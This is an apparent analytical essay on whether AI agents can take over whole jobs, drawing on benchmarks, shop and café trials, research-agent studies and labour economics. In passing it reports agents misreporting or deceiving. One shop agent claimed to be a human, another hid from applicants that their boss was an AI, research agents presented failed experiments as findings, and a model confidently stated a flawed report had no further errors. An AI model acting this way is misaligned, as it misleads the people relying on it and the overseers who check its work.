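For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones. This protects well against preparation for particular games, which may not help with others. For example, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The private games protect less well against training on hundreds of new games in the same style. The foundation says it wants to discount systems that have had such training, but developers seldom reveal what they train on.

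The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months would be expected if developers had started training on such games, or if models had become better at exploring and planning in general. Astra's 96.7% without extra reasoning might be due to long practice, though Astra could also have done some of its thinking in its visible replies. In OpenAI's one example from outside the benchmark, Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's training data ended. The game is a sequel, though, so Sol may have known many of the rules already.

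If developers did train for it, the private games would be held-out tasks of a trained kind, and the score would measure p rather than q. The score would still be interesting, because every game has its own rules, so a model that practised on other games would have learned how to work out the rules of a new one. Patel expects reinforcement learning to produce this sort of ability in his sketch of how models will come to learn on the job. If the ability carried over to office work, training on a finite list of environments could produce a model that copes with situations missing from the list.

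The games are much easier to learn from than office work, though. Nothing changes until the player acts, most mistakes set the player back a few moves, and the player finds out at once when a level is complete. A support agent who handles a complaint badly may never hear about it. Marcus finds Astra's result impressive but thinks nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he suspects there will be "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

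### From one task to the next

In ARC-AGI-3, what a player learns in one game isn't meant to help with the next. *SkillRise*, a training method from July 2026, trains a model to carry lessons from one task to the next. It arranges related tasks in sequences that get steadily harder. The model alternates between solving a task and revising a document of useful advice, which it receives again at the start of the next task.

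Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each task separately, so it gives a model no reason to write anything down for later. In SkillRise, the score for solving a task depends on that task, but the score for revising the document depends on how well the model does on the tasks that follow. More distant tasks count for less.

The team tested the method on ALFWorld's household chores, WebShop's product searches and ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks. It beat the strongest competing method by between 2.3 and 8.5 percentage points. More importantly for the argument about jobs, the model did better when the sequence of related tasks was longer. It attempted each task only once, so it couldn't have improved by retrying, and the document must have carried over something useful from earlier tasks. Employers want workers to improve with experience in this way, though the tests show it only on a small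 scale. They also compared the method with other training methods, not with people, and a sequence of similar chores is much shorter and less varied than six months of office work.

Zhu and colleagues instead studied which skills belong in the weights and which in written files. Their method trains general habits, such as recovering from an error, into the weights and keeps instructions for particular tasks as text, from which the software picks the relevant parts. On tasks that the model finds easy, the software also checks how often the model succeeds without the instructions. If removing them makes little difference, the model has probably memorised a shortcut, and the training penalises it.

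In ALFWorld, the model trained on picking up, cooling and cleaning objects. The team then also tested it on heating objects, examining them and handling two at once. Across ALFWorld and WebShop, the method beat its strongest rival by 2.2% on familiar kinds of task and by 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. However, the model received ready-made instructions for the unfamiliar tasks, so the experiment tested how well it uses instructions rather than whether it can learn enough to write them. The result still matters for coverage, because the developer may not need to have trained the model on a task if a firm can describe that task well.

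One model can also use notes written by another. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 out of 100 using manuals GPT-5.6 had written. This is a software company's own result on public games, which the foundation does not accept as a measure of progress. It is still a fair counterexample to Patel's saxophone example, because one model did learn from another's written notes. But the rules of a puzzle game are much easier to write down than instructions for playing an instrument, and probably easier than instructions for editing an interview.

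Evidence for learning by updating the weights comes mostly from the older ARC puzzles. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the examples it is given before it answers. The foundation credits this technique with a score of 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its 2024 competition. A year later, a team from NVIDIA won with 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training, many artificial puzzles and a model with only 4 billion weights. So a system can learn something useful from a handful of examples by changing its weights. But these systems typically adapt to one puzzle at a time, so the results don't show whether such changes can accumulate over months without damaging the model's existing skills.

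### The video editor

Patel and Amodei disagreed about how much of the video editor's six months of experience a model could get by reading. Amodei thought that a model with full control of a computer could learn the job by studying past work and asking the staff questions. Patel objected that he had tried for years to give models simpler jobs, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rated their work at about seven out of ten and said that even if models mastered the computer, he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. When asked for a date, Amodei guessed that there was a roughly even chance of an AI matching an editor with six months' experience within one to three years.

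Amodei is right that a context window of a million tokens can stand for days of human learning, at least of the kind people do by reading. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which takes around 50 hours, or six working days, to read at 250 words a minute. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or twenty times as long. If the editor works on one three-hour interview a week, and people speak at 150 words a minute, six months of transcripts come to about 940,000 tokens. This nearly fills the window before any edits, comments or video are added.

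Patel asked about context windows of 10 or 100 million tokens, and Amodei called longer windows an engineering problem, not a research problem. In mid-November 2026, nine months after the interview, IT之家's weekly ranking *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) still listed windows of 1 to 1.1 million tokens for the leading models whose window sizes it gave.

Models also use their context window less reliably as it fills up. GraphWalks tests this by having the model follow links through a large network described in its input. With inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.8%, according to Google's figures in ASCII's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* reports scores of 90.6% to 99.7% for the same models, presumably on shorter inputs, but doesn't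 state the length. Patel was right to worry about long inputs, though the best of these models still scored 84% close to the limit.

However, a model doesn't have to hold everything at once, because it can search old edits when it needs them. People don't remember every interview either. But searching only helps if the model does it, and some models seldom did on the newer version of APEX-Agents.

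Amodei accepted Patel's point that a codebase already holds most of what a newcomer needs to know. But he concluded that if reading the code gives a model what a new engineer takes six months to learn, reading can replace experience wherever the record is good enough. They mostly agree about programming, but disagree about how complete the records are in other fields. Neither SkillRise nor Skill0.5 can settle this disagreement, because their tasks are easy to describe in words. An editor's record is probably only partly complete. The finished episodes and earlier cuts exist, but the reason Patel preferred one cut to another may have been mentioned only in conversation, or never.

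The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no written record, and Astra learned them by trying things and noting what happened. A model could learn an editor's job partly in this way, by proposing cuts and seeing which ones Patel accepts. It would get far fewer chances, though. Astra can see the effect of each move it makes, but a weekly programme produces only 26 episodes in six months, and the audience's response to each depends on the guest as much as on the editing. Twenty-six results are also far too few for the kind of training that CoreCraft used. For the next few years, an AI editor would probably have to depend on Patel's comments on each draft and on good notes about them, so the quality of those notes matters more than the size of the model's context window.

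## Agents given a whole role, in trials and in firms

Since 2025, a few organisations have put AI agents in charge of whole roles for weeks or months instead of giving them separate tasks. The trials are small, and none had a person doing the same job for comparison. But unlike most benchmarks, they test whether an agent can work out for itself what needs doing, such as finding someone to staff a shop on its opening day.

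### Shops and a café

Most of these trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that gives agents real money to spend. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the start-up's first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The agent lost money. At one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and Anthropic's employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

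For a second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added a chief executive agent that set goals and approved strategies. According to The Decoder, direct discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways fell by half and the shop began to make money. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, it is hard to tell which helped more. Andon Labs still handled the logistics. Such agents also remained easy to exploit. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal bankrupted another AI-run vending machine by persuading it to give away all its stock.

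In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the decisions about design, stock and hiring. People helped with permits. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs also formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when needed.

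Luna scheduled nobody for the opening day and had to persuade a new employee to come in at the last minute. It hadn't told applicants up front that their boss would be AI. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* adds that Luna placed large, unnecessary orders. Axel Backlund, one of the founders, thinks Luna can do a shopkeeper's individual tasks but may lack some strategic ability that a profitable shop needs.

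Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee, as Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by SFGATE.

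The losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which is a lot to earn back from candles and books, and an experienced shopkeeper might have failed at the same address. The opening day is better evidence, because Luna could write a rota and contact its staff but didn't notice in time that the shop needed someone there. Adding practice in scheduling to a model's training wouldn't necessarily prevent this kind of oversight.

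Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with an agent named Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else. Its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. The Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that Mona set up electricity, internet, food permits, accounts with wholesalers and job adverts, among other things.

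Mona did worse at daily operations. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It bought too much bread on some days, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Within about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

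Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window. In Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), she explains that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona completely forgets placing it. This is the simplest form of the problem from the previous section. It also looks fairly easy to fix. A list of past orders takes up little room, and the software could add it to the model's context before every purchase, so the agent wouldn't need months of experience to avoid reordering gloves the café already has.

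But written records only help if the agent consults them. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up called Hurumo almost entirely with agents for his podcast *Shell Game*. Each agent had a name, a title and a growing file of what it was supposed to know. Ratliff told UX Magazine that the agents used these files unreliably, and did "supremely stupid" things even when the files contained the right information. Kyle, the agent he made chief executive, could be charming on calls but was often unpredictably wrong. Ratliff concluded that a job isn't a bundle of skills, after finding it easy to make an agent competent at one task but much harder to make it useful in an organisation.

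That is close to Patel's position, but Ratliff's experience is an anecdote, and podcast producers have good reason to keep the funniest failures. He also notes, as a possible challenge to Patel's view, that people forget things too, and that firms have developed checklists and supervision around the ways people forget. Agents forget in ways that firms haven't learned to expect, so some of the chaos might disappear as firms adapt, even if the models don't change.

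### Long assignments with short instructions

A newer benchmark, *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), tests how well agents handle vague requests under controlled conditions, using 130 tasks that professionals in healthcare and finance created for Surge AI. Each task is a separate assignment rather than part of a simulated working day. The organisers estimate that a professional would take an average of 13.6 hours to complete a healthcare task and 16.6 hours to complete a finance task.

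The instructions average only 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. The shortest in healthcare is one sentence asking for a short write-up of a case for the next M&M (a morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors review cases that went badly). The agent gets about 20 to 25 files, many of them irrelevant or out of date, and has to infer from them what its job is and what to deliver. It has up to six hours and can't ask questions. A second AI agent then checks the result against an expert's criteria, typically around 50, and the work passes only if it meets all of them.

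In one task, a firm is about to send a new client the first reports on an investment fund, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send them. Someone has entered a share price given in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller errors, worth $132,000 between them, and recommended holding the reports. But it did not flag the wrong share price, and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

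Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 30 configurations the team tested, passing 24.7% of its attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. Claude Sonnet 5, a successor to the model Luna started on, passed none of its attempts in healthcare and 2.3% in finance. A shop run by today's best model might therefore do much better than Andon Market.

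Passing all of 50 criteria is a strict standard, and the paper gives no pass rate for human professionals, who would probably also miss a few. If a model met each criterion 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

of such tasks. A score of 24% could therefore come from excellent work with an occasional slip. But in that case more than 99% of attempts would meet at least nine-tenths of the criteria, and Opus 5.5 managed this in only 62% of its healthcare attempts and 58% in finance. So its mistakes cluster. When an attempt goes wrong, it often goes wrong in many places, as it would if the model had accepted a false premise early on and built the rest of its work on it.

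In one published failure, a model had to compare the cost of processing a company's cheques in-house with the cost of outsourcing. It counted electronic payments as printed cheques, used a figure of 2,838 for a year in which the company printed 138, and recommended the more expensive option. In another, a clinician plans to send home a patient diagnosed with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless weakness of the face. The records also mention neck pain and slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a problem with the blood vessels, then reasoned "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary" and judged the discharge reasonable.

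Reviewers had checked that the files were enough to solve each task, so missing context can't explain these failures. The model in the last example had the medical knowledge it needed but lacked the habit of challenging a colleague's request when the evidence was against it. The training experiments suggested that working habits carry over between fields better than knowledge does, so practice might fix this fairly quickly. Surge sells that kind of practice, which gives it a reason to publish benchmarks that models fail. Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Accounting* (2026) is the latest in a series that already covered tax and law.

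Even in DAYJOB, the agent still gets a sign that someone wants something. *AutoBuddy* (2026) removes that help too. It simulates an organisation with mail, chat, calendars and business software, places the agent in one employee's workspace on a particular day and leaves it to work out which tasks need doing. For example, an engineer's workspace holds the results of two training runs. One looks better but used more data, so the right decision is to promote the other. A test like this could measure the kind of failure that left Andon Market without staff on its first day.

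### Six days on a research question

AI research matters more than shopkeeping to the wider argument, because some people expect automated researchers to solve the problem of learning on the job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents can get with a whole research project. An agent worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent got six days for each, $3,000 to spend on Claude Opus 4.8, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded its paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

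The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who had answered a question about it beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

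Both papers failed badly, scoring a two and a one on a scale of one to six. The researchers who wrote the original papers liked some minor findings and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and then presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget unspent.

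A separate AI reviewer read each draft and never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents treated them all as about equally serious, and responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same question in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Review at NeurIPS is also quite random. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But the two AI-written papers were far from the borderline, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Both models tested are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be somewhat out of date.

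Roughly as one would expect from skill-by-skill training, agents were strong at programming, where developers have plenty of practice tasks with automatic graders, and weak at deciding whether a result was worth publishing, which is much harder to grade. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer could serve as the grader and so make research judgement trainable. They caution that nobody knows whether their reviewer can recognise good work. It was given only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

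### Software engineering

If training AI one skill at a time can automate any whole job, it should be able to automate software engineering, where practice tasks are plentiful and most of the context is in the code.

Amodei distinguishes several stages of automation. He told Patel that people had misunderstood his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, because they took it to mean that firms would need 90% fewer engineers. In between he places a series of steps:

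1. Models write 90% of the lines of code.
2. Models write all of them.
3. Models do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
4. Models do all of today's tasks, and engineers move on to new, higher-level work such as managing the models.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expects the last step to happen too, but he calls these "very different benchmarks from each other". Patel gave a good reason not to read much into the first two. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have long written all of those instructions, and programmers kept their jobs.

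The table collects the main figures on how far things have gone.

| Measure | Figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic, about itself |
| Overall speed-up from coding models, February 2026 | 15–20% | Amodei's estimate for Anthropic |
| Successful research tasks of 4–8 hours that still needed human intervention | over half | OpenAI, about itself |
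| Pull requests | 2.09 times baseline | He and colleagues, from 802 developers |
| Coding activity | up by as much as 180% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Software releases | up 30% | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |

Anthropic published its figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Claude's share of merged code, which is code accepted into the company's software, was in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei said in February 2026 that models wrote 90% of the lines at Anthropic. His number and the published figure may count different things, since not every line a model writes is merged. Either way, the first step is complete or nearly complete at Anthropic, and Amodei says some of its engineers have reached the second and no longer write any code themselves.

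Self-reported shares like these are weak evidence of how much more the engineers get done. In the interview, Patel brought up a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt that AI made them faster, although it made them about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that he sees the gains in how quickly it releases models. He estimated the gain at only 15 to 20%, even though the model writes nearly all the code.

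Measures of output are more informative. In a study by He and colleagues, 802 developers made 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program) as at baseline. They did not necessarily produce twice as much useful software, because the changes may have been smaller or less important.

In the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures apply to the same developers, those with the largest increase did more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software instead of producing more of it, but then users would probably have downloaded more.

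The third step requires models to finish whole tasks, and the best figure on this comes from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. Since this counts only the successes, the agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks alone. OpenAI reported the figure itself, but it had no reason to exaggerate how much help its agents need, so the figure is easier to believe than a claim about how much code they write.

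These are research tasks, and agents probably need less help with routine programming. Still, they look some way from completing 90% of tasks from start to finish. The leading developers seem to be between the second and third steps, in the job best suited to this kind of training.

### Why people are still involved

It matters why the remaining work falls to people, because more practice tasks can only remove some of the reasons.

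Missing skill is the clearest reason the agents fell short in DAYJOB and the research projects. They had the files, the computing power and often the relevant knowledge, but they accepted false premises or abandoned good ideas too early. Developers can train agents to avoid these mistakes if they can grade them. It is fairly easy to write criteria for a mistaken diagnosis, but much harder to score whether a researcher should have spent another 30 hours on a failing idea. On a real project, it may take months to find out.

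The café's trouble was missing context, which better records could supply. Software firms already have such records in their code, so missing context probably explains less of the work still left to humans in programming than in running a shop.

Much of the remaining work in programming is review. If the number of pull requests doubles and a person still reads each one, review takes twice as long. This could explain part of the gap between coding and releases, though the figures don't show it directly. Review would still be necessary even if agents were usually right, because their failures are hard to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol's memo on the fund contained correct explanations of two real errors and a confident statement that there were no others. A reader would have had to go back to the original price screens to find the $25.7 million mistake.

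An attempt by Opus 5.5 at a DAYJOB task cost an average of about $7 in healthcare and $11 in finance, so a firm could easily afford several. But someone must then decide which is correct, and when three attempts in four fail, that may take a large fraction of the time needed to do the work by hand. More reliable models would reduce the need for checking, perhaps gradually, since a firm might first stop checking the kinds of task where it hasn't caught a mistake for months.

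Some human involvement comes from choice or law, so better training wouldn't remove it. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. Duties like these may take only a few hours a month, but a person still has to be responsible for them.

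Amodei thinks large firms also adopt AI more slowly than it improves, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of developers. Patel called this sort of explanation "cope". He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one that works, yet firms hire people all the time. He is probably right that paperwork can't be the main obstacle while agents still fail three-quarters of DAYJOB's tasks. Paperwork may explain more of the slow adoption as agents improve. In programming, it seems to delay adoption by a matter of months, and Amodei says many big firms are already cutting short their usual purchasing process there.

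## Economic theory: what an untrained remainder costs

Better training could fix some of the failures in those trials, but training a skill that only one workplace needs may not be worth the money.

Patel illustrates this in his December 2025 essay with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist there expected AI progress to be slow. When asked what AI would struggle with, she described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for this would be easy. Patel objects that someone would have to build a training pipeline for the way her laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next peculiar task, and he thinks this would take more work than it saved. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has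 to build a training pipeline for every small part of their jobs.

### When it pays to train for one more task

Training a model for a task pays if

users × yearly saving per user × years of use > fixed cost + running costs.

The fixed cost covers the examples, the grader and the training. The running costs cover computing and maintenance over the whole period.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pipeline for recognising macrophages costs $50,000 to build and $1,000 a year for each laboratory to run. It saves each laboratory 100 hours of a biologist's time a year, worth $5,000 at $50 an hour. After five years the laboratories change their methods and the pipeline becomes useless. Each laboratory would have saved $20,000 after running costs, so at least three would have to share the pipeline to recover the cost of building it.

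| Over five years | One laboratory | 100 laboratories, one shared pipeline | 100 laboratories, a pipeline each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | $25,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Fixed cost | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Running costs | $5,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net result | −$30,000 | +$1.95 million | −$3 million |

The pipeline would be profitable if at least three laboratories used the same kind of slide. But if every laboratory needs its own pipeline, the loss is $30,000 per laboratory, however many there are. The AI researcher may have been assuming that slides look much the same in every laboratory, and Patel that they differ.

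Patel's podcast has the same problem. In May 2025, Sholto Douglas told Patel that models would probably get "incredible" at whatever he wanted if someone built a reinforcement learning loop for the show. Douglas may be right, but only one podcast would be paying for that loop. Suppliers of training environments also charge more when they can't spread their costs. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale to one developer costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

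Transfer lowers the fixed cost. In the example, a pipeline saves one laboratory $4,000 a year after running costs, so the laboratory could sensibly pay at most $20,000 for it. If a model has learned from other laboratories' slides and needs only a tenth as many new examples, its training might cost $5,000 and pay for itself in 15 months. So transfer can make a task worth automating even if the model still needs some training for it.

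Learning during use could lower the cost further. If the biologist could teach the model in 20 hours by correcting its mistakes, her time would cost $1,000, which the laboratory would recover in three months, and nobody would have to build a pipeline. But this works only if 20 hours of corrections are enough. Patel points out that the online learning companies have shipped so far relies on millions of users teaching a model the same thing. His example is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests code edits and learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. No single laboratory could provide that much feedback, so for now it would have to rely on examples and notes in the model's input.

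### What general models changed

Economists have tried to estimate how much work passes a test like this. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier research had measured only whether AI could affect a job, which is a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt it. They studied computer vision, comparing the cost of a sufficiently accurate system with the cost of the labour it would replace. At the prices of the time, only 23% of the wages that US businesses paid for vision tasks went to work that was attractive to automate, according to a passage that Gaskell quotes in *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team predicted that firms would quickly automate the tasks that were already profitable to automate, and would automate the rest only when AI became cheaper or was sold in new ways.

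General models are one of those new ways. A firm no longer has to start by paying for its own vision system, because a developer has already spread the cost of a general one over many customers and many kinds of task. Sometimes that model is good enough as it is. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a successor to the 2024 study, that for many other tasks the firm still has to pay for its own data or a larger model to reach the accuracy it needs. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to how much automation is cost-effective today, but the fixed cost hasn't disappeared.

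Li and colleagues also let firms automate part of a task, which matters because accuracy gets much more expensive as it approaches perfection. Suppose the first $5,000 of training lets the model handle 80% of the dots on the slides, and another $45,000 raises this to 99%. A single laboratory would gain from the first step, which saves $4,000 a year before running costs. The second step saves only another $950 a year, so the biologist would still handle the hard dots, assuming the model can identify them. If a hundred laboratories with similar slides shared the model, both steps would be worth paying for.

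The study's estimates, which cover 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations, show the same pattern. If each firm has to pay for its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to those tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. If all firms doing a task can share one system, the percentage rises sharply, and firms that adopt it typically automate most of the task. The 11% and the older 23% come from different methods, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that vision tasks have become harder to automate. Li's team expects its conclusions to extend to language models because their accuracy also improves with diminishing returns, but it has calibrated its economic model only for vision.

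### Could developers pay for every job?

In 2025, Douglas thought the cost of training for every job was no obstacle. He told Patel that existing methods could automate white-collar work even if research stalled, provided developers collected enough of the right data. He called the effort "so trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries at stake. Trenton Bricken, his colleague at Anthropic, agreed that it would be worthwhile even if people had to teach the model every task, and both expected white-collar work to be automated within five years.

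The start-up Mechanize has published a similar argument about spending. It sells training environments, and its long-term goal, according to Mechanize, is to enable the automation of all valuable work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much computing a practice task uses. If a model makes 64 attempts, writes 500,000 tokens in each and costs $15 per million tokens to run, one training run costs

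64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

per task. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. The company's founders reason that a developer who spends this much on computing shouldn't economise on the task itself, and they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each one.

These prices allow a rough test of Douglas's claim. The US Department of Labor's catalogue divides the economy into 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks, according to Li and colleagues. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 practice tasks for each of those tasks, at $2,000 per practice task, and spends another $2,400 on computing for each one. The total would be about $83 billion, or less if the developer left out the catalogue's many physical tasks. Patel puts the wages of knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the training replaced just 1% of $10 trillion in wages, it would save $100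 billion in the first year. So Douglas seems to be right about the common tasks, if 1,000 practice tasks are enough for each.

The result is very different for skills that only one workplace needs. Suppose an office has ten people who each earn $80,000 and spend 10% of their time on tasks peculiar to that office. If those tasks fall into 20 kinds, and each kind needs its own $50,000 pipeline, automating them all would cost $1 million and save $80,000 a year. That would take over 12 years to pay for itself, even with no running costs. A million such offices could save $80 billion a year, but their pipelines would cost $1 trillion. A larger total wage bill doesn't shorten the payback period, because the costs grow along with the savings.

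Recording people at work might be cheaper than writing practice tasks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a scenario in which 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, producing more than 300 years of experience per job. Even if a developer paid all of them a full salary of $80,000 a year, covering all 1,016 occupations would cost about $27 billion. But Forethought expects this much data to be enough only after AI research has produced an AI that learns much more efficiently. That AI would still have to learn the skills of a particular role more slowly, by shadowing the person who does it.

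Firms may also refuse to hand over recordings that would help train their competitors' AI. Forethought expects developers to offer exclusive deals, under which an AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. This would protect the firm's secrets, but one customer would again have to pay the whole fixed cost.

Mechanize, like Amodei, relies on transfer more than on covering every job separately. In *How to fully automate software engineering* (2025), its founders accept that models beat most engineers at narrow coding tasks but still can't do the whole job. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* suggests having models rebuild existing software, which could supply the tens of thousands of years of practice the company thinks they need to generalise. These practice tasks would be cheaper to produce in bulk, but the plan would still depend on transfer.

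### How the remaining tasks limit the gains

If some tasks aren't worth training for, people will keep doing them. Economists usually analyse this with a task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed, and that Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, reviews. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and the firm gives each one to whichever of the worker and the machine does it more cheaply. It therefore automates a task if

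hourly cost of the machine / machine's hourly output < wage / worker's hourly output.

For example, a support agent who costs $30 an hour and answers ten tickets an hour costs $3 per ticket. An AI that answers tickets for $1 each takes over that task, but a person still investigates a bad batch of parts if the AI's computing and mistakes would cost more than the person's wages for that work.

Automation reduces the range of tasks that people do. But it lowers a firm's costs, so the firm may sell more and need more of the work that remains. Automation may also create new tasks for people, such as checking the AI's answers. Wages and employment can rise or fall, depending on which of these effects are larger.

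The remaining tasks also limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of k and the rest takes as long as before, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a / k).

| Share of working time that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

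When AI speeds up half of the work, speeding up that half further hardly helps, because the other half takes as long as ever. When AI speeds up 99% of the work, a faster AI makes a big difference. Time spent checking also limits the speedup. If a person needs six minutes to check work that used to take an hour, the speedup k on that work can't exceed 10, however fast the AI is.

A worker who produces 5.3 times as much could still lose their job. The firm can meet its existing demand with about a fifth of its staff, so it keeps everyone only if it can sell about 5.3 times as much. Demand for software might grow that much. In June 2026, Patel said he would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work. Demand for answers to complaints about computer parts probably can't grow that much.

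The formula assumes that the firm needs the tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, the firm might do more of what AI makes cheap and less of the rest, for instance by offering instant written help and cutting back telephone support. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, uses a single fixed number for how easily human and AI labour can replace each other. The paper calls this quite simplified, since the real relationship probably varies between tasks and over time.

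### When one poor step spoils the product

Slow work delays a product, but bad work can ruin it. Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 takes its name from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of a product is the quality of its steps multiplied together:

Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

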